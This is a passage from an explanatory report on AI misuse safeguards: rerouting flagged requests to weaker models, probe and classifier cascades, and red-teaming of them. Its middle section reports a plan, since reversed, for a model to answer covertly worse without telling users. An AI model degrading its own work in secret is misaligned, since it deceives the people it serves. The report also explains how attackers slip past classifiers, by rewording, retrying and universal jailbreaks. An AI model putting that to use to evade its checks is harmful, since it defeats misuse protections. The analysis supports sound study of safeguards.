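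General answers were often unsafe, because even an overview with no instructions can reveal a weak point or explain how an attack works. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered it concretely. Small changes in wording also moved models from safe to unsafe answers, a weakness that safe completions were supposed to fix.

Partial answers also make a service harder to measure. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of its dual-use biology prompts and gave partial help on at least 10% of them. "Partial help" ranged from a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer toward something harmless, and a refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these. *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids the problem by changing how the model refuses but not which requests it refuses, so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives.

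Safe completions can complement classifiers, because allowing a request is less risky when the model holds back dangerous details. In the example at the start of this section, suppose such training reduced the damage of answering a harmful request from 100 to 30, and the other values stayed the same. Rerouting would then start at 9.1% instead of 1.2%, and far fewer harmless users would get the weaker model. But the damage has to stay at 30 even when attackers reword a request many times. The results on rewording suggest that a company should test this before raising any thresholds.

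## Rerouting flagged requests to a less capable model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model whose safety plan depended heavily on rerouting. Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, while Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists what these classifiers detect: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work that would speed up frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

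When a request was flagged for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place. When a request was flagged for AI development, Fable at first still answered, but Anthropic deliberately reduced its ability and didn't tell users. Anthropic dropped that arrangement for AI development almost immediately.

### Broad detection with a mild response

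The launch classifiers covered whole subjects, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic argued that the same question can help a researcher or an attacker, so a narrow filter would miss too much. According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and planned to improve precision afterward.

Fallback made this breadth easier to defend. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage in which Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The passage also gives an early estimate that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback.

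That still leaves room for many false flags. Suppose that 5% of sessions had a fallback, that one session in 1,000 was malicious, and that the classifiers caught every malicious one. Then 49 of every 50 rerouted sessions would be harmless, a precision of 2%. With the values assumed earlier, blocking was worthwhile only above a 9.1% chance of harm, so blocking all these sessions would not be justified. Rerouting was worthwhile above 1.2%, so rerouting them all would be justified on average, although many individual requests would have a chance of harm well below 2%.

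Anthropic kept its older, narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which still block requests. A less capable model might therefore answer a virology question, while a request for help with a weapon gets no answer. This is similar to the lowest-cost policy in the running example, which rerouted doubtful requests and blocked the most suspicious ones, but Anthropic uses separate classifiers instead of two thresholds on one score.

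### How much the fallback takes away

Rerouting prevents only the harm that the stronger model could cause but the weaker one couldn't. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same cyber tasks, with Mythos 5's safeguards off, so the results roughly indicate that difference.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Successes removed by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a full working exploit for a Firefox flaw | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
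| Find a flaw in open-source software and gain control over what it writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 44% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

Switching to the less capable model removes most of the danger from requests to write an exploit, but hardly any from requests to reproduce a known flaw. With the same assumed losses as before, and if damage falls in proportion to the models' success rates, rerouting is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1.1% for exploits and about 13% for known flaws. The real gap between these thresholds is probably smaller, because harmless users also lose less from rerouting when the two models are about equally good.

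The stronger model may do some of the work before the weaker one takes over, because an agent's early steps can look like ordinary debugging. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the cyber classifiers (a probe that uses little compute, backed by a language model) flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The delay may not matter much in practice, since Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on several other cyber tests when a flag led to a block.

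The company can make rerouting more or less severe by changing the fallback model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model, while requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques still go to Opus 4.8. A more capable fallback model is more useful to wrongly flagged users, but also to attackers.

### The same flag in different products

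At launch, what happened after a flag depended on how the person was using Fable.

| Where | What happened after a flag | How people could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answered | A notice named the model |
| API (for developers) | The service blocked the request, unless the developer had set up a fallback | The reply gave a reason and a category |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus 4.8 answered, and users couldn't change this | The software recorded an event in the session |

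The API refused flagged requests by default instead of rerouting them, which undercuts the argument for broad detection. Anthropic had accepted many false flags because rerouting was a mild response, but developers who hadn't set up a fallback had wrongly flagged requests refused outright. The default is defensible, since a company that has tested its product on one model may not want another to answer without its consent. But the same classifiers were used for both responses, and a threshold that suits rerouting is too low for blocking.

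According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, automatic fallback at first worked only on Anthropic's own API and its platform on AWS, and only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Developers on other platforms had to write their own retry code. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a more flexible system, in which developers can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one for each category of harm. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and requests refused in those categories stay refused.

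Even when a developer has set up a fallback model, the API returns the refusal if that model is overloaded or the developer has used up its rate limit. Anthropic warns developers to leave enough capacity for fallback requests, which will otherwise end in refusals when traffic is heavy.

A single flag can also affect later messages, so one mistaken flag can keep a harmless user on the less capable model for the rest of a conversation. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, which avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop again. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and switching back may not work for long because the classifiers check the original request again.

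Users of the apps can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. This suits people who would rather rephrase a question than accept a weaker answer, but it also suits attackers looking for wording that won't be flagged.

Anthropic charges for some refusals, partly to discourage attackers from probing its classifiers with thousands of variations of a request. As of September 2026, API customers pay for a request that a classifier stops before any output if the category is biology, frontier AI development or the extraction of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says false positive rates are low in these categories, but harmless users who are flagged still pay. It doesn't charge for cyber refusals that arrive before any output.

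### Harmless requests that triggered a switch

Complaints began within a day. Claburn (2026) reported in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were having trouble with harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a test in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable answered it normally a day later.

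Classifiers might flag a message as harmless as "hello" because they check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A greeting typed into a coding tool may arrive with a lot of other text, and the user can't easily tell which part caused the flag.

Anthropic had warned that its safeguards would catch harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

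The 95% figure is a poor guide to the experience of the people most affected, such as toxicologists, who might see a switch in almost every conversation. Anthropic's help page still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but most of the improvement was in everyday health and educational questions. Toxicologists using Fable still got most of their answers from Opus, and less conveniently than if they had used Opus directly.

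### Benchmark scores from two models

Rerouting also made it difficult to measure how good Fable was. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, independent testers could either let Opus answer the flagged questions and publish a blended score, or count every refusal as a failure. The blended score is closer to what app users get, while counting refusals as failures is closer to what developers get from the API without a fallback.

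The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. The difference of 37.62 percentage points consists of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Opus therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in Fable's higher score.

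Whether flagged requests fell back to another model hardly affected Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. The classifiers didn't matter for many kinds of work, but comparing only the overall scores would have badly misled a developer building a tool for chemists.

Another firm, Artificial Analysis, had tested Fable before its launch and found that it fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index. The firm included Opus's answers in Fable's score, which ranked first.

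Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, shows why it is hard to separate the models' work. Its evaluators ran Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which recorded each switch between models in a log but not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to tell which model had done what. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over. Across all tasks, Fable and Opus together scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

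The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback, because the tasks the classifiers diverted, often scientific ones, may have been harder or easier than the rest. A fair comparison would run the same tasks with and without the classifiers, but that requires testing Mythos 5, which outsiders couldn't access.

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, are probably the best measurement of how much the fallback lowers performance. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The classifiers stopped Fable in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus finished the work. Rerouting a fifth of the trials thus removed about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus. The gaps are only a few points, so chance may account for some of this. The classifiers may also tend to fire on the tasks where the stronger model is most useful, or switching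 models halfway through a task may itself lower performance. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, so the classifiers made almost no difference.

Other testers stayed out because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks and false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because that would have exposed its private questions. Testers also had little time. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to a notice in a later model's instructions, quoted by Willison (2026).

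### The hidden safeguard

A paragraph on page 13 of the original system card drew the angriest reaction. Anthropic has since replaced it, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the wording. According to the original wording, if a classifier detected work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips, Fable would keep answering, but less effectively, instead of falling back to another model. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

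Anthropic named three ways of doing this. It could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behavior. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of the model's weights. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 in every million requests, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

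Anthropic's stated reason was that rival developers might use Claude to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried about the developers most willing to break that rule.

Critics raised two objections, and making the safeguard visible could settle only one of them. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cyber and biology filters and found them intellectually consistent, but he objected to secrecy. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

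Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, so showing users a notice does not address his objection. He argued that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

Anthropic reversed its decision late on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologized. Requests that the AI-development classifier flags now go visibly to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

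### How secrecy affects the threshold

Anthropic had defended hiding the safeguard by arguing that a hidden one could be narrower. A visible notice helps attackers find wording that gets through, so the company has to cover a wider range of requests beyond those it wants to stop.

The running example shows how large that margin might be. At threshold B, 30% of attackers get through on a single try, but 83% get through at least once if they can see each flag and get five independent tries. To bring that 83% back down to 30%, the service would have to cut its miss rate on each try to about 7%, which requires a threshold near A. That threshold flags about 20 times as many harmless requests as B.

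The argument has some force, but it depends on attackers being unable to tell when they are getting weaker answers. An AI developer who asks for faster training code can run the code and time it, or send the same request from another account or to another company's model. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard in a public document, so anyone doing this kind of work had reason to check.

Secrecy also makes each false flag more harmful, since a researcher might spend days looking for a mistake that the safeguard introduced. Suppose secrecy raises the harm to a harmless user from 1 unit to 10, while rerouting a harmful request still prevents 80 units of harm. The probability that a request is harmful must then exceed 11%, rather than 1.2%, for rerouting to be worthwhile. A hidden safeguard therefore needs to be narrower, whether or not that is achievable.

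That calculation leaves out people whom the classifier doesn't flag. When Fable gave a poor answer about machine learning, users couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary error had caused it. Academics studying the model would have had the same doubt about their results. A hidden response makes people distrust even the answers that no safeguard has altered, whereas a visible one burdens only the people who receive it.

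The company also loses information when it hides a safeguard from users. Anthropic fixes its visible safeguards partly from users' reports of wrongly flagged requests. Users can't report a flag they never saw, so Anthropic would have had to find the hidden safeguard's mistakes itself, and outsiders could not have tested its 0.03% estimate.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has also rerouted conversations to a model meant to handle them better. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A false flag therefore didn't mean a less capable answer, but it might still mean a slower one or a change of tone in the middle of a personal conversation, which matters to people who picked a model for its manner. Because a false flag would reduce capability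 so little, OpenAI could reasonably reroute on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse.

OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity in 2026 was closer to Anthropic's. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February, it rerouted requests it suspected were risky to the older GPT-5.2. Security professionals could apply for trusted access to keep using the newer model. Anthropic also has a verification program, but according to its help page, the program applies to Opus, the fallback model. A verified security team's flagged requests to Fable are still rerouted to Opus, which can then give the team more help.

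## Cascades of cheap and expensive checks

A company that isn't sure whether a request is harmful can reroute it to a weaker model or examine it more closely. Close examination is usually too slow and expensive to run on everything. In a cascade, a cheap check runs on all traffic and passes the suspicious items to a more expensive check, which makes the decision. Some companies add human reviewers as a last stage.

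Kramár and colleagues trace the design to Viola and Jones (2001), who worked on rapid object detection. A program looking for faces in a photograph has to test thousands of patches, hardly any of which contain a face. Quick tests can discard most patches, so the slower tests run only on the few that might contain one. Misuse is similarly rare, so a classifier that uses little compute can clear most requests to a chatbot.

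### The arithmetic

In the running example, threshold A flags 9,990 harmless requests a day. In a cascade, those requests only go to a second check, and the people who sent them may not notice. The company can therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch 95% of harmful requests.

Suppose the second check costs 100 times as much per request as the first. It flags 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and 5% of the harmless ones.

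| Policy | Harmful requests flagged, of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged | Cost, compared with the costly check on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A alone | 950 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Threshold B alone | 700 | about 500 | 1% |
| Threshold A, then the costly check | 855 | about 500 | 2.1% |

The cascade wrongly flags about as many requests as threshold B but catches 155 more harmful ones. With the losses assumed earlier (100 for a miss and 10 for a false block), blocking everything the cascade flags loses 19,500 a day, compared with 35,000 for blocking at B.

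The cost of the checks follows a simple formula:

relative cost = c₁/c₂ + e

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs per request of the cheap and expensive checks, and e is the share of traffic that the cheap check escalates. In the example, the two terms are 1% and 1.1%. The first term is the minimum cost, however few requests are escalated. If the cheap check cost a third as much as the expensive one, a cascade could cut the bill by at most a factor of three. The second term varies with the traffic. If a disease outbreak in the news led the cheap check to escalate 5% of requests, the bill would nearly triple.

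The second check's task is also easier than the first's, because 8.7% of the requests it receives are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. After correction for the base rate, a score of 0.9 means about a 46% chance of harm on escalated traffic, compared with 0.9% on all traffic. The true figure for escalated traffic is probably lower, because harmless requests flagged by the first check are more likely than other harmless requests to get high scores from the second.

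This precision comes with more misses, because a request is flagged only if it exceeds both thresholds. The first check misses 50 harmful requests and the second misses 95 more, for a miss rate of 14.5%. An attacker needs to get past only one of the two checks. If each check can block a request by itself, an attacker has to get past all of them, but any one of them can also block a harmless user.

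### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses cascades to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls the components constitutional classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The system Anthropic described in 2025 refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made later versions cheaper.

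The 2025 design had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, got past it partly because the answer classifier didn't see the prompts that explained the answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers found fewer ways past it, but it cost 50% more to run.

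The next version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and used about a third as much compute. To limit false positives, the researchers allowed the second classifier, running alone, to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with ChatGPT. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their red-teaming data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

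This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. The second-stage classifier was newer and more efficient, which alone cut compute by a factor of 3. By the formula above, if the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of requests, the cascade uses 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The cascade itself therefore roughly halved the compute. The first stage accounted for about 77% of what remained, so escalating fewer requests would have saved little, and further savings had to come from a more efficient first stage.

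### Adding a probe

Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because it has to produce a score after every token, while the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph and differ only later, when one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because half of the conversations that begin that way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the training error at each position t by

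w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the probe's logit at position t, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't cause a flag, and the sum runs over all positions s in the conversation.

If the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. When the conversation is harmful, the low scores in its harmless opening add almost nothing to the error. When the conversation is harmless, nearly all of the correction applies to the false alarm at the end. False alarms need heavy correction because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

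The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 red-teaming conversations. It did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one when all three were limited to flagging 0.1% of WildChat conversations. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which the flag rate on ordinary chats would not show.

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a probe on all traffic and a separate classifier on whatever the probe escalates. The decision depends on both logits:

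z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a request a logit of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined logit is 1.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.79. The pipeline may therefore still flag a request whose wording misleads only the classifier.

Anthropic tested the system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which runs a classifier on live traffic and records its flags without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about 8 times less compute than the earlier cascade and 40 times less than the single exchange classifier. The formula gives nearly the same reduction from the earlier cascade, since a first stage that needs almost no compute lowers the relative compute from 43% to 5.5%.

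| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for the study | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The researchers' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% did not come from the probe or the cascade. The cascade without a probe also refused less traffic than the final system did. These figures are shares of all traffic, not false positive rates, because some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. The firm result is that the probe greatly reduced the compute needed for the checks while keeping refusals at a similarly low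 level.

### What the red-teaming showed

Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field. The test had eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system, red-teamers found one such attack, and nobody got all eight answers at that level of detail.

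That is the lowest rate of the four systems, but the counts are too small to rank them with confidence. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade before it, the chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries would have been about 50%. Even at the 2025 design's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward before testing the two cascades, and the systems guarded different models.

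The participants also may not have been the strongest attackers. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

An attacker who gets past a classifier may also get worse answers from the model. Two attacks on the 2025 design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

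### Two thresholds on one probe

In the Gemini study, the first check, a probe, can also flag requests by itself. It clears any request that scores at or below a lower threshold and flags any that scores at or above an upper one. Requests in between go to a general-purpose language model, which makes the decision alone.

With thresholds A and B, the service in the running example would immediately flag every request scoring above B and run the expensive check only on the 9,740 requests scoring between A and B. If that check again flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, the service catches 925 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 975 harmless ones. Compared with sending everything above A to the expensive check, it catches 70 more harmful requests and wrongly flags about 475 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly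 flagging about 7 harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues pick the thresholds by starting with a policy that sends every labeled example to the language model, then handing examples back to the probe from both ends of its ranking. At each step, they choose the end where the probe adds less error for each call saved. The more obvious method, widening a band equally on both sides of the probe's usual threshold, doesn't account for the fact that mistakes at the two ends are rarely equally common or equally bad.

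Suppose letting the probe clear the 1,000 lowest-scoring requests would add 2 errors, while letting it flag the 1,000 highest-scoring would add 30. The procedure starts by having the probe clear the lowest-scoring requests. Some steps reduce total error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Continuing until the probe handles every request gives the lowest error available at each level of spending, and takes little more computing than sorting the examples.

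For some levels of spending, the best policy chooses randomly between two pairs of thresholds. The policy with the lowest error never requires randomness. This helps security, because an attacker could repeat a request under a random policy until it got through.

### How the Gemini study counts errors

Kramár and colleagues define error in that search as a weighted average of several error rates. They give a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic unrelated to security, 5 to misses, and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

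The weights apply to error rates, and attacks are rare, so a single miss counts for more than a single false block. At a base rate of 0.1%, weighting the false positive rate 10 times as heavily as the miss rate makes one miss count as much as about 100 false blocks. The low weight on security questions is a choice to let a classifier refuse security professionals fairly often as long as it rarely refuses anyone else.

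An earlier version of the measure gave misses a weight of 1, but the researchers raised it after seeing extremely high miss rates. With the old weight, the probe they selected had a lower error than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.88% against 1.32%), but with the new weight, Flash had the lower error (2.04% against 2.64%). A company therefore has to decide how bad a miss is before it can judge whether a probe is good enough by itself.

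The probe and Flash together had a lower error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. Sending more requests to Flash beyond that point made the results worse, because Flash replaced some of the probe's correct decisions with wrong ones. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

The error bars are wide, and most overlap. Each probe in the comparison was the best of 100 training runs, and another 100 runs might have produced a noticeably different one. The researchers also chose the best settings using the test results, which usually makes a method look slightly better than it is.

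The study reports that about 8% of requests were deferred to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. If every request cost the same to check, a fiftieth of the cost would mean deferring 2% of requests, so the appendix's figure fits better unless the deferred requests were unusually short. The study still informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to detect cyberattack misuse.

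### Fable 5's cyber detector

In the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, as in Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe checks all traffic, and the decision combines its output with that of a separate language model. Anthropic says the training data emphasized long agentic tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

ExploitBench consists of such tasks, with up to 300 turns per attempt, and the detector flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Because an agent working on a benchmark doesn't disguise what it is doing, this result shows that the detector recognizes exploit development but provides little evidence of how well it withstands an attacker.

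Several tests addressed that question more directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that worked for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. In a public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that each worked on one task and none that worked on most tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards.

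The bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers might do. The public part also tested similar classifiers on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5 itself. Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a modest claim because anyone can use the model for months.

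### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

For ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, the first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the text with a taxonomy of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. OpenAI applied the system to all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

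A first stage that filters by topic escalates students' homework along with suspicious requests, so the second stage has more to check. But the first stage doesn't have to recognize harm, and attackers may find it harder to hide that a question is about biology than to hide why they are asking it.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Recognize text about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
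| Reasoning monitor | Recognize dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose the first threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related text. The low precision means that about a quarter of the escalated texts aren't about biology, which matters little at this stage. The monitor's figures come from deliberately hard examples, such as borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary requests is probably higher.

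Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80% for the whole chain, but this is only a rough estimate because the tests used different data. The 4% of biology text that the first stage misses might contain almost no dangerous requests, or a great many if attackers learn to disguise the topic.

The reasoning monitor runs only on text that the topical classifier flags as biology, so an attacker who gets past the classifier also avoids the monitor. OpenAI therefore overstates the protection from these two tiers when it presents the system as defense in depth, in which an attacker would have to "bypass our model refusal behavior and all layers of system protection". The attacker still has to overcome the model's safety training and get past the topical classifier at every point where it runs.

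OpenAI has since added checks more like Anthropic's. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of two new models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The company also scans certain conversations in real time and runs automated systems that look for patterns across conversations.

### Errors a second check can't repair

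Improving the second stage cannot recover a harmful request that the first stage clears. In the running example, the first check misses 50 harmful requests a day, and the second would have caught 45 of them at its usual rate.

The loss can be much larger when the input differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests, because a few harmful sentences barely changed the average. The probe they selected, which uses the highest average over any ten tokens, missed 3%. Flash, the language model, missed 6%. With the simple probe as the first stage, the cascade would have missed nearly all of these requests, although Flash could have caught most of them.

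One way to avoid such losses is to run the expensive check on everything that seems important enough. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began using tools to monitor all of the model's work for misaligned behavior, meaning harmful actions the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

### Stages that make the same mistakes

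The running example assumes that the second check clears 95% of the harmless requests it receives. Two classifiers trained on the same data may make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second check would clear fewer. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the 9,990 harmless requests that reached it, the service would have about 5,000 false flags a day instead of 500. Shared mistakes do less damage on harmful requests, because the second check then mostly misses requests that the first has already let through.

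A probe and a separate classifier seem to overlap less than two separate classifiers do. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked red-teaming conversations, the rankings of two separate classifiers agreed more closely than those of the probe and a separate classifier, although all had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's logit with a separate classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the logits of the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights for the probe and the classifier worked almost as well.

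### Tuning the stages together

If a team wants to miss at most 5% of harmful requests but sets each of two stages to miss 5% of the harmful requests it receives, the system will miss 9.75%. Tuning the stages separately also keeps false positives further below their limit than necessary. In Anthropic's first cascade, the second-stage classifier reached the 0.1% limit on WildChat when it ran alone. In the cascade, the first stage cleared some conversations that the second would have flagged, so the whole system probably stayed under the limit. If so, the engineers could have lowered the second stage's threshold and caught more attacks without exceeding 0.1%.

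The Gemini search sets both thresholds together, which avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't change the probe or the language model. Kramár and colleagues mention methods that go further and train the first classifier to be uncertain about the cases where the second can help. These methods might find better cascades, but they complicate training, while the threshold search works on any trained probe.

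More stages also mean more software that can break. While testing their systems, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. They recommend end-to-end testing as a security measure.

### Flags that come late

Even a correct flag can't prevent harm that has already happened. Fable 5's detector took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt on ExploitBench. By then, an agent might already have worked out how to trigger the flaw, and the user would still have those results after the conversation was rerouted. A lower threshold might flag attempts sooner, but it would also interrupt more programmers doing ordinary debugging.

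Slow checks cause a similar delay within a single answer. OpenAI warned that users of ChatGPT Agent might briefly see forbidden biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the record of the agent's steps, before the monitor blocked the final answer. The company considered it unlikely that this information would be detailed enough to enable harm. Probes and exchange classifiers reduce the delay by scoring the text as the model writes it. No stage can detect misuse in the first part of a conversation if that part is indistinguishable from harmless work.

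## Human review, account bans and reports to the police

After the model has answered, a company can still close the account, report the user to the police or have a person read the conversation. Each of these can stop what the user does next, though none takes back the answer. They also let a company act on evidence that no single request contains, such as a pattern over several weeks.

### How many flags people can read

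In practice, services often set the threshold according to how many reviewers they have. Threshold A in the running example produces 10,940 flags a day. If each reviewer reads 200 a day, which allows 2.4 minutes per flag over eight hours, the service needs about 55 reviewers on duty every day, or 77 on staff if they work five days a week. Six reviewers on duty can read 1,200 flags a day, roughly the number that threshold B produces. The reject option described earlier ignores this limit because it assumes that a reviewer is always free.

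When reviewers get more flags than they can read, the order of the queue determines which harms they catch. A hypothetical example has three kinds of flag and assumes that reviewing a flag prevents all the associated harm.

| Flag | Probability of harm | Damage if harmful | Expected harm | Minutes to review | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Malware, in a long coding session | 30% | 500 | 150 | 20 | 7.5 |
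| Threat of violence | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 25 |

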